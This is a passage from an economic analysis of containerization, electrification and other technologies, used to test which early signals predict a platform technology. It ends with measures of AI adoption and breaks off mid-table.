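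The crane mattered as much for ships as for docks. In early 1966, Time's *Shipping Better by the Box* described a ship that would leave port in 12 hours instead of 72. If a ship had been spending two-thirds of its time in port, that cut would let it make 2.25 times as many voyages a year. Larger ships then became worth building because they would no longer spend most of their lives idle.

Larger ships and stacks of containers needed different ports. Old ports had narrow piers in the middle of cities, while a container port needs deep water, room for cranes and plenty of land for sorting boxes and trucks. New York and London were reluctant to spend much on an unproven technology, so shipping lines often installed their own cranes at small, little-known ports. New container ports at Newark and Oakland took business from the old docks of New York and San Francisco.

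Trucks and railways had to carry the same boxes inland, and the obstacle there was that every shipping line had its own design. McLean's company, Sea-Land, used 35-foot containers, the longest that American highways allowed, while others chose much smaller ones that a forklift could move. The corner fittings that cranes gripped also differed. A factory that packed its goods in one line's container might have to wait for space on that line's ships, and could send the goods only to ports that the line served.

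Talks on a common size began in 1958 at the urging of the US Navy, which feared having to supply troops with incompatible ships and containers. In 1961 the Federal Maritime Board announced standard dimensions (8 feet wide, 8 feet high and 10, 20, 30 or 40 feet long) and said that only container ships designed for them could receive federal construction subsidies. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted these lengths in 1964, along with a few smaller sizes that Europeans wanted, and added standards for strength and lifting in 1965. *Diffusion of Containerization* (Rua 2014) dates the approval of the international standard to 1967 instead. Bernhofen and colleagues may be dating an earlier step in the process, which lasted until McLean let the whole industry use Sea-Land's corner-fitting patents royalty-free.

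Containerization also required changing rules or getting around them. Federal regulations barred trucking companies from owning ships, so in 1955 McLean sold his profitable truck line and bought a marginal shipping line. Dockworkers' unions knew that containers would eliminate thousands of jobs, and employers agreed to pay displaced workers only in the early 1960s, after repeated strikes on both coasts.

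### What was visible in 1966

Containers still carried less than 1% of total trade in 1968, according to *Where we have been*, a history by the container transport insurer TT Club. But that total includes oil, ore and grain, which were not suited to containers. At the Port of New York and New Jersey, containers carried 14% of general cargo (goods other than bulk commodities) in 1967, according to *Why Containerization Didn’t Reduce Ocean Shipping Costs, At First* (Bridgman, 2021). In Britain that year, a year after the country got its first container port, they carried about 20% of the trade in goods that engineers classed as suitable for them. The share of suitable uses is the better measure of how fast a technology is displacing the old way, but it depends on someone listing those uses, and the list tends to grow, as it did when refrigerated containers made food suitable.

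An observer could also have worked out the cost-share benchmark. Levinson cites congressional staff who reported that ocean freight alone came to about 12% of the value of American exports in 1961 and 10% of the value of imports. According to Time, quicker turnaround could cut the cost of ocean shipping by more than 25%. A 25% cut would have saved about 3% of the value of exports and 2.5% of the value of imports. That is a good return for an improvement in cargo handling, but it gave no reason to expect a change in where the world makes its goods.

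Complementary investment pointed the other way. By 1966 shipping lines had paid for cranes, ships and whole port terminals, and they were committing to more. American Export Isbrandtsen was converting two ore carriers, and American President Lines planned to switch nearly all of its transpacific freighter service to containers by 1967. A shipping line that builds its own port facilities because the established port won't is paying well above the price of the box to get the benefits of the system, much as the South Carolina cotton mill paid extra for group drive. However, most of the money came from firms that already owned ships and were worried about competition from air freight. Time magazine described the container as their belated response.

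Redesign was clear within transport. Trucking and shipping had been separate industries with separate regulators and prices, but McLean was selling a single journey from factory to customer. Commercial Motor's *Container drill*, from June 1967, reports a speech by J. MacNaughton Sidey, a member of the British Railways Board, who compared the container with Ford's mass production. In his view, a common module imposes a discipline that "draws the separate parts together to make a single, or flow-line system". Sidey was describing a platform only a year after the container reached Europe.

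Containerization first reorganized the firms that move goods, and later those that make and sell them, such as manufacturers and shops. In the first decade, there was little sign of the later change. Factory electrification had nothing quite like this sequence, because the firm that bought the motor was also the firm that had to rearrange its machines.

In 1966, an observer looking for new types of firm could have pointed to Sea-Land, a shipping line whose founder thought like a trucker. Most of the others appeared soon afterwards, once the standards were in place. Container leasing companies could then expand their fleets because any shipping line could use their containers, and shippers could try containers without buying them. According to TRAC Intermodal's *TRAC's History*, the founder of the leasing firm Interpool had worked on the standard corner fitting before the company started in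 1968. By 1971 there were enough lessors to form a trade association, according to IICL's *About the industry*. European railways jointly formed Intercontainer in 1967 to carry containers across borders. Seven container businesses founded the insurer TT Club in 1968 because other insurers would cover cargo from port to port but not containers on land.

Each of these firms sold something that had no market until several industries were using the same container. Their appearance was a sign that a system was forming, but it came one to five years after the standards, so it was more useful for confirming that containerization was a platform than for predicting it.

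### What McKinsey measured

The British government commissioned the consulting firm McKinsey to study containers before it spent heavily on ports, and five years later McKinsey measured the results. Bernhofen and colleagues compile its figures for Britain and Europe:

| Measure | 1965 | 1970/71 |
|---|---|---|
| Cargo handled per dockworker-hour | 1.7 tons | 30 tons |
| European loading ports for ships to Australia | 11 | 3 |
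| Insurance on imports, Australia–Europe | £0.24 per ton | £0.04 per ton |
| Cost of capital tied up in transit, Hamburg–Sydney | £2 per ton | £1 per ton |

The average ship size more than doubled over the same years. The drop from 11 loading ports to three (Hamburg, Rotterdam and Tilbury) is probably the best evidence of redesign in the table. Shipping lines stopped calling at the other eight and railways brought the cargo to the remaining three, whereas a cheaper way of loading ships would have lowered costs at all 11. By 1972, trains ran between a single British ocean terminal and six inland terminals for the Far East service alone.

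The more than seventeenfold rise in dock productivity in the table compares container terminals with the old piers. The change for a whole port was much smaller. Bridgman finds that output per hour in the Port of New York and New Jersey rose by 38% between 1966 and 1970. The two figures are consistent. If 31% of a port's cargo moves in containers, as in New York in 1970, and dockworkers handle that part 17.6 times as fast, the port's average productivity is about 40% higher than it would be without containers. Someone who had seen only the port-wide average would have badly underestimated the effect of full conversion.

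The savings on insurance and capital were small. Cargo on the Australian route was worth about £60 a ton, and the journey time dropped from 70 days to 34. At 15% interest, the cost of capital tied up in transit fell from about £1.73 a ton to £0.84. Cheaper insurance brought the total saving to about £1.20 a ton by McKinsey's rounded figures, or 2% of the value of the goods, on one of the longest routes in the world.

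Buyers may have valued speed much more than the interest rate implies. *The Local Impact of Containerization* (Brooks, Gendron-Carrier and Rua, 2018) cites an estimate that each day in transit costs between 0.6% and 2.1% of a good's value. Even at the lower figure, 36 days would be worth more than 20%. But the estimate comes from later trade, and shippers of wool or machinery in 1970 were probably more patient. The paper also cites pilferage losses of roughly 25% before containers. This is hard to reconcile with McKinsey's insurance cost of only 0.4% of cargo value, unless owners bore most of the theft losses themselves.

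### Countries adopted faster than firms

Britain's use of containers for suitable cargo rose from 20% in 1967 to about 80% in 1973, then levelled off during the oil shock and recession. Japan's rose from 20% in 1970 to more than 80% in the late 1970s. American factories took about thirty years to go from 5% to 78% electric drive. Containers may have spread faster partly because a few dozen shipping lines, railways and port authorities could convert most of a country's trade, whereas each factory owner had to decide about electricity separately.

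The worldwide pattern is more mixed. Rua found, in data on 684 ports, that 68 countries had a container port by 1977 and almost 90% of the sample did by 1983. Half of all countries had adopted within about 20 years, compared with 35 years for trucks, 44 for cars and 79 for freight railways, according to earlier research that Rua cites. But the share of cargo in containers grew much more slowly, and rose rapidly only after about half of the countries had built a port.

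Rua's explanation is that countries and firms faced different decisions. A country joined the network by building one container port, and joining was worth more when more of its trading partners already had one. Several poorer countries that traded heavily with the early adopters, including Colombia, India, Nigeria and the Philippines, had adopted by 1971. Each exporting firm then had to pay its own fixed cost of switching, which fell as standards spread, as leasing companies grew and, in the 1980s, as carriers began to combine small loads from several firms in one container. The length of a country's railways also mattered, because a container port with poor inland connections is of little use to a factory. Counting adopting countries therefore gives an early signal but tends to overstate how widely containers were used, since a low-income country with a single crane counts as much as Britain.

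Chance also helped containerization, in ways that no signal available in 1966 would have shown. In 1967 McLean won a contract to use container ships to supply American troops in Vietnam, and by 1970 half of the military cargo on critical routes was in containers. The Defense Department paid for the round trip, so Sea-Land's ships, which would otherwise have returned empty, could stop in Japan for whatever cargo they could get. From 1968 Japanese manufacturers used this space to export televisions and stereos in large numbers.

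### Why freight rates misled

For many years, shipping prices made the container look like a failure. Hummels (2007), in *Transportation Costs and International Trade in the Second Era of Globalization*, found that ocean freight had fallen little as a share of the value of goods since the 1950s, and that ocean rates rose between 1974 and 1984. Higher oil prices offset much of the savings from containers.

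Oil can't explain the years before 1973. Good data for those years were lacking until Bridgman found a neglected set of government estimates. Freight costs fell from 10% of the value of American imports in 1965 to 6.7% in 1973. But most of that fall came in 1965–66, before containers were common in foreign trade, and costs were flat from 1967 to 1972 while containers took over. Between 1966 and 1970, freight costs fell least for the goods that were easiest to put in containers.

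Bridgman argues that dockworkers captured much of the gain. In New York, output per hour rose by 136% between 1966 and 1975. In a competitive market this would have cut labour costs per ton by about 58%, and the wage part of those costs fell by 45% relative to the price of goods. But from 1966 union members were guaranteed at least 1,400 hours' pay a year, whether or not there was work, and the total cost of labour fell by only 14%. On the Pacific coast it fell by 37%, compared with the 65% expected from productivity growth. One union covered all the ports on each coast, so shipping lines could not avoid it by using a nearby port. The savings reached freight rates about a decade later, as these payments shrank.

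The disappointment was widespread at the time. In March 1976, twenty years after the *Ideal-X*, *Container-ship results cause disenchantment*, a story in a New Zealand newspaper, quoted the chairman of a dairy company as saying that container rates had generally risen as fast as rates on conventional ships. Poor terminal planning and labour problems had at times cut handling to four containers an hour, compared with the twenty that the 1959 crane could manage.

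Some later accounts instead overstate the savings. The St. Louis Fed's *The Role of Innovations in Global Trade* credits containers and the system around them with cutting transport costs for most goods by "one, two and possibly three orders of magnitude". That is roughly right for the labour needed to load a ship, but it doesn't fit Hummels's or Bridgman's freight figures. Brooks and colleagues cite a more modest estimate, based on Turkish export data from 2013, that containers lower variable shipping costs by 16% to 22%.

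Price may be a poor early signal because it can stay flat while the technology behind it improves greatly, if workers or suppliers with bargaining power keep the gains or if another cost rises. In containerization, tons handled per hour, the time ships spent in port and the number of ports on a route all changed years before the freight rate did.

### How much trade did containers create?

Bernhofen and colleagues tried to measure containerization's effect on trade in two ways, and got estimates that differ by a factor of about 70. They used product-level trade data for 157 countries from 1962 to 1990, and treated a pair of countries as containerized once both had handled containers at a port or railway terminal. They then compared trade growth in containerized pairs with growth in other pairs, controlling for changes that affected all of a country's trade or all trade in a product.

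Among 22 rich countries, container adoption was associated with an increase in trade of 0.987 log points in the first five years, a further 0.842 in the next five and 0.766 in the five after that. These add up to 2.595 log points, or about 1,240% more trade after 15 years (e^2.595 − 1 ≈ 12.4). This is more than six times the estimated effect of joint membership of GATT, the main treaty on tariffs.

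Pairs of countries that expected their trade to boom had more reason to build container ports, though, so Bernhofen and colleagues checked whether trade was already growing faster before adoption. Among the rich countries it was not, in their main specification, but this result did not hold in every variant they tried. In the sample of all countries, trade was clearly growing faster beforehand. They conclude that the extra trade can be attributed to containers "only with caution".

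Their other method compares products, which avoids some of this problem. German engineers had classified goods in 1968 by whether they suited containers. Among rich countries that had adopted containers, trade in suitable goods grew by 17.4% more than trade in other goods over five years, and then the gap stopped widening. This estimate is more convincing as a causal effect, but it probably understates the total effect because improvements in ports and railways also helped goods that did not travel in containers.

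Some of the 17.4% may be due to trade policy, because the product comparison controls for tariff cuts that were the same in every country but not for those that differed between countries. Bernhofen and colleagues argue that it is hard to think of anything besides containerization that would have favoured only goods that fitted in a container, but Bridgman points to the Kennedy Round, a set of tariff cuts that governments phased in between 1967 and 1972. It made its largest cuts on manufactured goods, which are mostly containerizable. Between 1967 and 1973, American tariffs and freight costs together fell by 5.8 percentage points, and tariffs accounted for 5.6 of them.

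In the trade model that Bridgman uses, with an elasticity of 8, a saving of 2% to 3% of the value of goods raises trade by roughly 14% to 21%. The 17.4% estimate is about what a pure cost reducer would have produced, though the match is loose because Bridgman chose the elasticity to fit the growth of American exports. To get 1,240% from the same model, the delivered cost of goods would have had to fall by about 31%, which is several times the whole cost of ocean freight in 1961. Containers probably led firms to reorganize production on a huge scale, and the larger estimate probably also includes a good deal of growth that had other causes. The trade data alone can't separate the two.

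### What the forecasters missed

Many people in the shipping industry thought containers would fill only a niche. The Journal of Commerce's *The 1800's*, a history of shipping that extends into the twentieth century, recounts that New York's port officials announced a new Manhattan pier for conventional cargo and passengers a few days after the *Ideal-X* sailed. Executives of the established lines thought regulation and operating difficulties would limit the container's uses. These objections were sensible, and they had been decisive in 1931.

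Professional forecasters made the subtler mistake of applying the cost-share method to shipping, holding products and factory locations constant. Levinson, quoted by Bernhofen and colleagues, found that through the 1960s one study after another projected existing trade forward and assumed that the cargo would gradually move into containers. In the late 1950s, the Harvard economist Benjamin Chinitz predicted that containers would help the New York region's factories by letting them ship to the South more cheaply than their rivals in New England and the Midwest. He thought the clothing industry, the region's largest manufacturer, would not be affected because its costs did not depend much on transport.

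Forecasts about the transport system itself were more accurate. In July 1966, when the first ships built to carry only containers held about 1,000 of them, McKinsey reasoned that container ships would have the same economies of scale as oil tankers and could one day carry more than 10,000. By 2017 the largest held over 21,000. McKinsey had the easier task because the economics of ships were already visible, while Chinitz needed to know what thousands of manufacturers would do when distance mattered less. McLean misjudged fuel prices twice. He bought fast, fuel-hungry ships just before the oil crisis of 1973 and slow, economical ones before fuel prices fell, and his second shipping company went bankrupt in 1986. In The New York Times' *The Container That Changed the World* (2006), Levinson said that almost everybody who dealt with containers "got the story wrong" at some point.

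Chinitz and the others did not account for customers redesigning their own businesses. In *The Box*, Levinson describes how reliable delivery, together with computers, let companies such as Toyota and Honda receive parts as they needed them instead of keeping large stocks. Bernhofen and colleagues date the main effect of these methods to the 1980s. Buyers could also look for suppliers farther away. Between 1972 and 2002, the number of varieties of goods that Americans imported quadrupled, a gain for consumers that one study valued at nearly 3% of the economy. For New York, the result was the opposite of the prediction. Levinson (2006) argues in *Container Shipping and the Decline of New York, 1955–1975* that cheaper freight handling meant factories no longer had to be near their suppliers and customers, and that manufacturing left the city, first for other parts of the country and then for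 abroad.

Brooks and colleagues measured where economic activity went. They used differences in harbour depth before containers, which had little to do with local demand. Simply comparing counties with and without container ports would mislead, because ports may have converted where business was already growing. Container ships sit much deeper in the water than their predecessors, and dredging a shallow port is extremely costly, so ports that were already very deep were cheaper to convert. By this method, counties within 100 km of a container port gained about 70% more population between 1950 and 2010 than they otherwise would have. Employment rose by less, wages hardly changed, and the effect faded to nothing beyond about 300 km.

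Most of the gains went to counties that began with few people and little manufacturing, where land for a container yard was cheap. Of the ten largest American ports in 1955, Manhattan and Newport News never converted, and only Norfolk and Los Angeles are still in the top ten. An observer in 1966 who used traffic to predict the leading container ports would have picked mostly the wrong ones. Harbour depth and the price of the land behind the harbour, both on record at the time, would have been a better guide.

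## Testing the signals on other technologies

Historians have studied the early years of electrification and containerization closely because both succeeded. Anyone who searches the beginnings of two successes for early signs will find some. Those signs help a forecaster only if they were usually absent from technologies that did not become platforms. Suppose that nine in ten platforms attract heavy investment in their first decade, but so do nine in ten other technologies. A forecaster then can't use heavy investment to distinguish platforms from other technologies. Statisticians call the ratio between the two frequencies the likelihood ratio, and here it is 1.

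Hindsight also affects which years count as a technology's first decade. The container's record looks impressive if the count starts in 1956, but if it started with the American railways' sealed boxes of the 1920s, the container would have been judged a failure after the regulator's 1931 ruling.

Diesel locomotives, civil nuclear power, 3D printing and blockchain are useful comparisons because each showed at least one promising signal early on. Their early records are mostly dates, orders and a few counts, so it is easier to tell whether a signal appeared than how strong it was. 3D printing and blockchain may still become platform technologies, since electric motors supplied less than 1% of factory power ten years after their first use.

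### Four technologies that looked promising

The diesel locomotive was a cost reducer that spread fast. In 1939 General Motors sent a diesel freight locomotive on a tour of about twenty American railways, covering more than 80,000 miles. Diesels made up roughly a tenth of American locomotives in 1945, a third in 1950 and nearly all by 1960. They used much less energy than steam engines for the same work, did not stop for water and spent less time in the repair shop. One crew could also control several coupled together.

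Judged by adoption share, the diesel locomotive would have looked far more important than the electric motor. Railways invested heavily in it, closed their steam workshops and retrained their mechanics, often with help from General Motors. Supplier advice is therefore a less specific signal of a platform technology than it seemed from Detroit Edison's service to factories. General Motors, a car maker, was also a major new supplier that displaced the established builders of steam locomotives. But a factory that sent its goods by rail still loaded the same wagons at the same siding and had no reason to change how it worked.

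Containerization also changed transport before it changed the customers' businesses. But an observer in 1966 could have seen that Sea-Land's door-to-door service cut across the boundary between trucking and shipping, while the diesel left the boundaries between firms unchanged.

Civil nuclear power attracted heavy investment. Britain opened Calder Hall in 1956 and the United States opened Shippingport in 1957, and governments paid for much of the early development. American manufacturers then sold utilities complete plants at fixed prices and lost money on them. Utilities ordered about fifty reactors in 1966 and 1967, when nuclear plants still produced less than 1% of the country's electricity. In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission expected about 1,000 reactors by 2000. The number peaked at 112, and utilities cancelled more than a hundred orders as costs rose and demand for electricity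 slowed.

France did better with standardized designs and came to produce most of its electricity from reactors. But a kilowatt-hour from a reactor is identical to one from a coal plant, so factories and households gained no new capability to reorganize around. At most, nuclear power could make an existing input cheaper. The early prices were also misleading, because the fixed-price contracts hid what the plants cost to build.

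3D printing had patents, start-ups and publicity. In 1986 Charles Hull received a patent on a way to build solid objects layer by layer, and co-founded 3D Systems. For the next two decades, firms used 3D printers mainly for prototypes. Cheap desktop printers appeared around 2009, when an important patent expired. President Obama praised the technology in the 2013 State of the Union address. Between early 2014 and early 2016, shares in 3D Systems lost about 90% of their value.

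Some users did redesign their products. Makers of hearing aids switched almost entirely to printed shells, and General Electric printed a jet-engine fuel nozzle as one piece instead of assembling it from about twenty parts. Despite redesign in these few niches, printing accounts for well under 1% of manufacturing forty years after Hull's patent.

A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers keep in agreement without a central record-keeper. Bitcoin put one into use in 2009. Over the next decade, start-ups raised billions of dollars by selling digital tokens, new kinds of firm such as cryptocurrency exchanges appeared, and industry groups wrote shared technical standards. Agrawal and colleagues mention the view that blockchain lowers the cost of verification, which comes close to describing a cost reducer.

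Established industries mostly ran blockchain trials. Maersk, the shipping company, and IBM launched TradeLens in 2018 to put container paperwork on a blockchain, but closed it in early 2023 after failing to get enough cooperation from the rest of the industry. The Australian stock exchange abandoned a blockchain replacement for its settlement system in 2022 and wrote off about A$250 million. The use of dollar-pegged tokens in payments has since grown, so this verdict may change. The new firms served mainly people who already held or traded cryptocurrencies, whereas container leasing companies served shipping lines that had existed for decades. A new type of firm is therefore a better signal when its customers are in older industries.

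### Looking for platforms in patents

Case studies cannot show how often a signal appears, so some economists have turned to patent records, which cover every field of technology. Each US patent cites earlier ones that it builds on, and these citations leave a trail from an invention to its later uses. Hall and Trajtenberg (2004), in *Uncovering GPTs with Patent Data*, followed this trail through nearly three million US patents granted between 1967 and 1999. ("GPT" here is short for general purpose technology.) They selected the 780 most cited, each with more than three times as many citations as a patent at the 99th percentile, and examined the roughly 160,000 citations to them. Their main measure, generality, captures how widely the citations spread across technical fields:

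generality = 1 − the sum of the squared shares of citations from each field

A patent whose citations all come from one field scores 0. If the citations come equally from ten fields, it scores 1 − 10 × 0.1² = 0.9.

The individual measures pointed to different fields. The patents that scored highest on generality were mostly in chemistry, partly because the patent office divides chemistry into many closely related classes. Growth in patenting favoured computing. Long citation delays mostly identified older fields such as packaging, although Hall and Trajtenberg had expected them to be a sign of general purpose technologies, which take a long time to spread.

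They then looked for patents in the top fifth on generality, on the generality of the patents citing them, and on growth in their patent class over the next five years. Twenty of the 780 passed. Eighteen of these were in information and communication technology, including seven on object-oriented or windows-based software and four on internet commerce and communication. The other two were for absorbable surgical sutures and a process used in papermaking and sewage treatment.

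This looks like the right answer for the 1980s and 1990s, and Hall and Trajtenberg call the exercise "a qualified success". The evidence is that the patents that passed are concentrated in one field. Their number is not impressive in itself. If the three measures were unrelated, about six of the 780 patents would pass by chance (780 × 0.2³), and Hall and Trajtenberg repeated the exercise with five versions of the generality measure, so chance could produce a total of 6 to 31. The growth measure probably accounts for much of the concentration, since the fastest-growing patent classes were mostly in data processing. Hall and Trajtenberg also warn that firms had begun to patent more to protect themselves in lawsuits and licensing negotiations, which may have inflated citations in computing.

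Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas applied similar measures to electricity in 2004, and it failed the test. *In Defense of Electricity as a General Purpose Technology* (Kander, Enflo and Schön, 2007) reports that they compared the citations that American patents from the 1920s received between 1976 and 2002, in four categories (electricity, chemicals, mechanical and other). Electricity patents were broader in scope and more original when they were new, but later patents cited them less often, from a narrower range of industries and over a shorter period. Moser and Nicholas concluded that chemicals and other fields met the criteria at least as well.

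More likely, the test was faulty. Kander and colleagues argue that once a technology is general enough, it becomes common knowledge and inventors stop citing it, which is why they "find electricity everywhere but in the patent statistics." Someone designing an electric heater today wouldn't cite a patent from the 1880s.

Kander and colleagues tested whether electricity use and energy productivity moved together over the long run in Swedish industry. The two moved together in machinery and chemicals between 1936 and 1987, even when each industry's energy use included the energy lost in generating its electricity. This supports the view that electricity did more than shift energy losses to power stations, but the test needs fifty years of data, so it can't be used in a technology's first decade.

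### What a failed test can prove

Bekar and colleagues object more broadly that none of the formal theories of general purpose technologies makes predictions about patents, so a patent test does not test the theory. Many of electricity's effects also left no citations. Much of the redesign of factories around unit drive was never patented, and patents for radios or household appliances usually did not mention that these inventions depended on electricity. Moser and Nicholas discounted an electrical contact, one of the most general inventions on their list, because its new feature was a silver-copper alloy.

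They add a logical point from the philosopher Karl Popper. Finding an angel would prove that angels exist, but failing to find one does not prove that they don't. Similarly, researchers can show that a technology has the characteristics of a general purpose technology, but the absence of some patents from a database does not show that it lacks them.

The objection to citations is hard to answer, but the logical point matters less for forecasting. A forecaster only has to decide how far to lower the odds that a technology is a platform when expected evidence is missing, not prove that it isn't one. Bekar and colleagues accept that looking can refute a narrow claim, such as that there is a visible angel in this room. They also say that a technology's status becomes "dubious" if nobody can find evidence for all six of their characteristics. A thorough search that finds nothing should therefore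 lower the odds somewhat, and the practical problem is to search where a platform would leave traces early.

Petralia (2017), in *Unravelling the Trail of a GPT*, tried to do this by reading the patents instead of their citations. A 1960 patent on a tape recorder, for example, cited only patents on communications and mechanical inventions, but its description was full of electrical terms. Petralia measured the growth of electrical patents, the share of other technical classes that used electrical vocabulary, and the number of other classes that appeared on the same patents as electrical ones.

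Electricity did not meet all three criteria until the beginning of the 1920s, about forty years after Edison's first central station and just as factory productivity began to surge. By then, electrical patents overlapped with a wider range of outside classes than mechanical or chemical patents did. Electrical vocabulary had reached less than 5% of the other patent classes in 1850 and more than 80% by the end of the 1930s.

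The early figures were ambiguous. Electrical inventions rose from 3.3% of US patents in 1880 to 6.5% in 1890, then fell to 5.3% in 1900, while factories were adopting motors faster than ever. Petralia also designed the measures knowing that electricity should pass, and compared it with broad fields such as chemistry, not with technologies that had disappointed, so the results don't show how often the method would give false positives.

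### What employers were looking for

Job advertisements appear sooner than patents, and they record firms that plan to use a technology as well as those that invent it. Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022), in *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?*, analysed 202 million American job postings from January 2010 to October 2019. They compared 21 technologies, including machine learning, 3D printing, blockchain, robotics, cloud computing and quantum computing, all of which had appeared between 1995 and 2019 in the "hype cycle", a list of emerging technologies by the consulting firm Gartner.

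This design avoids some of the hindsight problem because Gartner chose the technologies for the excitement around them, not for how they turned out. Some of the problem remains because Goldfarb and colleagues had to drop technologies, such as mobile phones and tablets, that did not correspond to a specific skill. This may have excluded some of the biggest successes.

They matched four measures to the standard criteria. For wide use, they used the Gini coefficient to measure how evenly a technology's job postings were spread across industries. It is 0 if every industry has an equal share and 1 if one industry has everything. For continuing improvement, they counted the research jobs that asked for the technology and calculated their share of all its postings. For invention by users, they measured how evenly those research jobs were spread across industries. This last measure comes closest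 to capturing the difference between a platform and a cost reducer, because a bank or hospital that hires researchers to work with a technology is probably trying to do something new with it.

Machine learning and related skills, including data science and natural language processing, consistently ranked at or near the top. Cloud computing and robotics also did fairly well on research. Most of the others looked unlikely to become general purpose technologies in their current form, and Goldfarb and colleagues did not single out 3D printing or blockchain as promising. The machine learning group also scored higher in 2019 than telecommunications, which other researchers had classified as a general purpose technology, although telecommunications was more mature by then.

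The data end three years before the release of ChatGPT, so researchers recorded this signal well before most of the events it bears on, which is rare. Goldfarb and colleagues also checked it against patent measures modelled on Petralia's. Three of the four job measures moved with the patent measures as expected, and the job data helped to predict them five years ahead. Changes therefore appear in job data before they appear in patent data, but the test does not establish that either predicts a platform. The method only ranks technologies and, as Goldfarb and colleagues point out, there is no agreed list of right answers to check it against. Research jobs may also involve using a technology without improving it, just as many scientists use microscopes without making better ones. The share of research jobs is the weakest measure, because it moved in the opposite direction to the patent measures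 and Goldfarb and colleagues had no prediction for it.

### Tests of generative AI

Newer tests mostly check whether AI meets the standard criteria. In a 2025 OECD paper, *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, Calvino, Haerle and Liu reviewed the theory and early evidence and added some descriptive analysis. They found that generative AI appears to be widely used, to keep improving and to prompt further innovation, and that it has "considerable potential" to qualify, although productivity gains may take time. This is weaker evidence than the job-posting study provides. Most technologies meet the criteria to some degree, as Jovanovic and Rousseau observed, so the finding is hard to interpret without comparing AI with technologies that did not become platforms.

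*The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity* (2026) compares patents for AI itself, conventional robots, and robots with AI built in, and tests whether the three follow common long-run trends in different countries. The patterns fit a technology that spreads mainly through its use in applied fields, and recent robot inventions seem to owe more to AI than to improvements in conventional automation. Such inventions come from users of AI, and a cost reducer would not prompt them. However, the relationships vary a good deal between countries, and it is unsurprising that AI is useful in robotics.

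The results of AI patent studies also depend heavily on what counts as an AI patent. Four established methods of identifying AI patents produce samples of 54,000 to 595,000, and only 1.37% of the patents appear in all four. AI patenting has slowed in recent years under one definition and accelerated under another. None of these tests measures whether users have reorganized their work, which was the most informative signal in the historical cases.

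### Which signals discriminate

Two further signals, falling prices and productivity growth, are unreliable even among successful platforms. According to Jovanovic and Rousseau, the price of information technology fell at least 100 times faster than the price of electricity had, so a platform's price need not fall steeply. Weak productivity figures are also poor evidence against a platform. Productivity growth was lower in the early years of electricity and information technology than in the decades before them. *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* (Ristuccia and Solomou, 2014) compares manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, and finds no general productivity boost from the spread of electric power.

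Shared standards are also a less useful signal than the container's history suggests. Electricity had no settled standard in 1893, when suppliers were still offering both direct and alternating current for the same mill. Railways, however, bought diesels in standard models, and blockchain groups wrote many standards. The container standard was different because firms in several industries had to accept it and rebuild their equipment to match.

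Six cases are a small sample for testing nine signals. If each signal appeared in half of all technologies, regardless of how they turned out, a particular signal would have a 1 in 64 chance of being present in both platforms and absent from all four comparison cases. The chance that at least one of the nine would fit that pattern is about 13%. No signal in the table separates the cases that cleanly, and the verdicts on which way each signal points are judgements.

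| Signal | Early electrification | Early containers | Comparison cases | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in the technology itself | Yes, mostly for lighting and railways | Yes, in ships, cranes and terminals | Yes in all four, very heavy in nuclear power | Misleading |
| Investment by users | Yes, and some paid extra for group drive | Yes by carriers, little sign of it among their customers | Heavy for diesels and reactors, mostly trials for blockchain | Weak, but better if users pay more than the cheapest way to do the old job |
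| Redesign | Yes, in a few factories | Yes, across shipping, trucks and railways | Inside railway workshops and in 3D-printing niches | Discriminates if it crosses the boundaries between firms or departments |
| New firm types | Central stations, mainly for lighting | Few before 1966, several by 1971 | Yes for blockchain, mostly within its own market | Weak, but better if the customers are in older industries |
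| Shared standards | No | Yes, from 1961 to 1967 | Yes for diesels and blockchain | Weak, but better if several industries adopt them |
| Patents | Share of US patents doubled in the 1880s, then fell | A few important ones, which Sea-Land released | Yes, prominent in 3D printing | Misleading as a count, weak as a measure of spread |
| Adoption share | 0.3% of factory power in 1889 | Under 1% of all trade in 1968, far more of suitable cargo | About a third of locomotives by 1950, under 1% of US electricity from reactors in 1967 | Misleading |
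| Price | Small saving on fuel | Freight costs flat while containers spread | Large savings from diesels, artificially low prices for early reactors | Misleading |
| Measured productivity | No surge until the 1920s | Large gains at terminals, much smaller for whole ports | Clear gains for railways that bought diesels | Misleading |

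## Measuring how far AI has spread

Adoption share is a poor early sign of a platform, but it shows how far AI has spread, and so which years in the records of older technologies to compare it with. That comparison needs a start date, and AI has several possible ones.

### When AI's first decade began

People usually date the current wave of AI from one of three events. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network for recognizing images, won a contest by a wide margin, and researchers across the field took up its methods. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text. In November 2022 the company released its chatbot, ChatGPT. The end of AI's first decade is therefore 2022, 2029 or 2032. Electricity and the container raise the same difficulty:

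| Technology | Start | End of first decade | Spread by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AlexNet, 2012 | 2022 | 3.7% of US employers in September 2023 |
| AI | GPT-2, 2019 | 2029 | Still to come |
| AI | ChatGPT, 2022 | 2032 | Still to come |
| Electricity | Edison's first central station, 1882 | 1892 | Under 1% of factory power |
| Electricity | Niagara transmission line, 1896 | 1906 | About 15% of factory power |
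| Container | Voyage of the *Ideal-X*, 1956 | 1966 | About 20% of Britain's suitable cargo (in 1967) |
| Container | Regular transatlantic services, 1966 | 1976 | About 80% of Britain's suitable cargo |

The figure for 1906 assumes steady growth between the censuses of 1899 and 1909.

How quickly a technology seems to spread depends on the chosen start date. An observer counting from 1882 would have concluded after ten years that factories had made almost no use of electricity, while one counting from 1896 would have found motors supplying about a seventh of factory power. The start date matters for AI too. If AI began with AlexNet, it had a slow first decade that ended just as ChatGPT appeared. If it began with ChatGPT, it is now four years old, the same age as the shipping container in 1960, before the industry had any standard sizes.

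A consistent rule would be to start counting from when customers first put a technology to ordinary work. For electricity that was the first factory motor in 1883, and for the container it was the 1956 voyage. The nearest equivalent for generative AI is probably 2020, when OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, or else 2022. Its first decade would then end in 2030 or 2032. The rule works less well for AI as a whole, because banks were using older kinds of machine learning to detect fraud long before 2012, and several of the surveys below count such uses as AI.

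### AI and older technologies at the same age

In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) date up to three events for each technology: a breakthrough, a first usable product and a mass standard. They count years from the first usable product.

| Technology | Breakthrough | First usable product | Mass standard | Spread at a similar age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1879–82 | Niagara line, 1896 | Not given | About 10% of factory power after 8 years |
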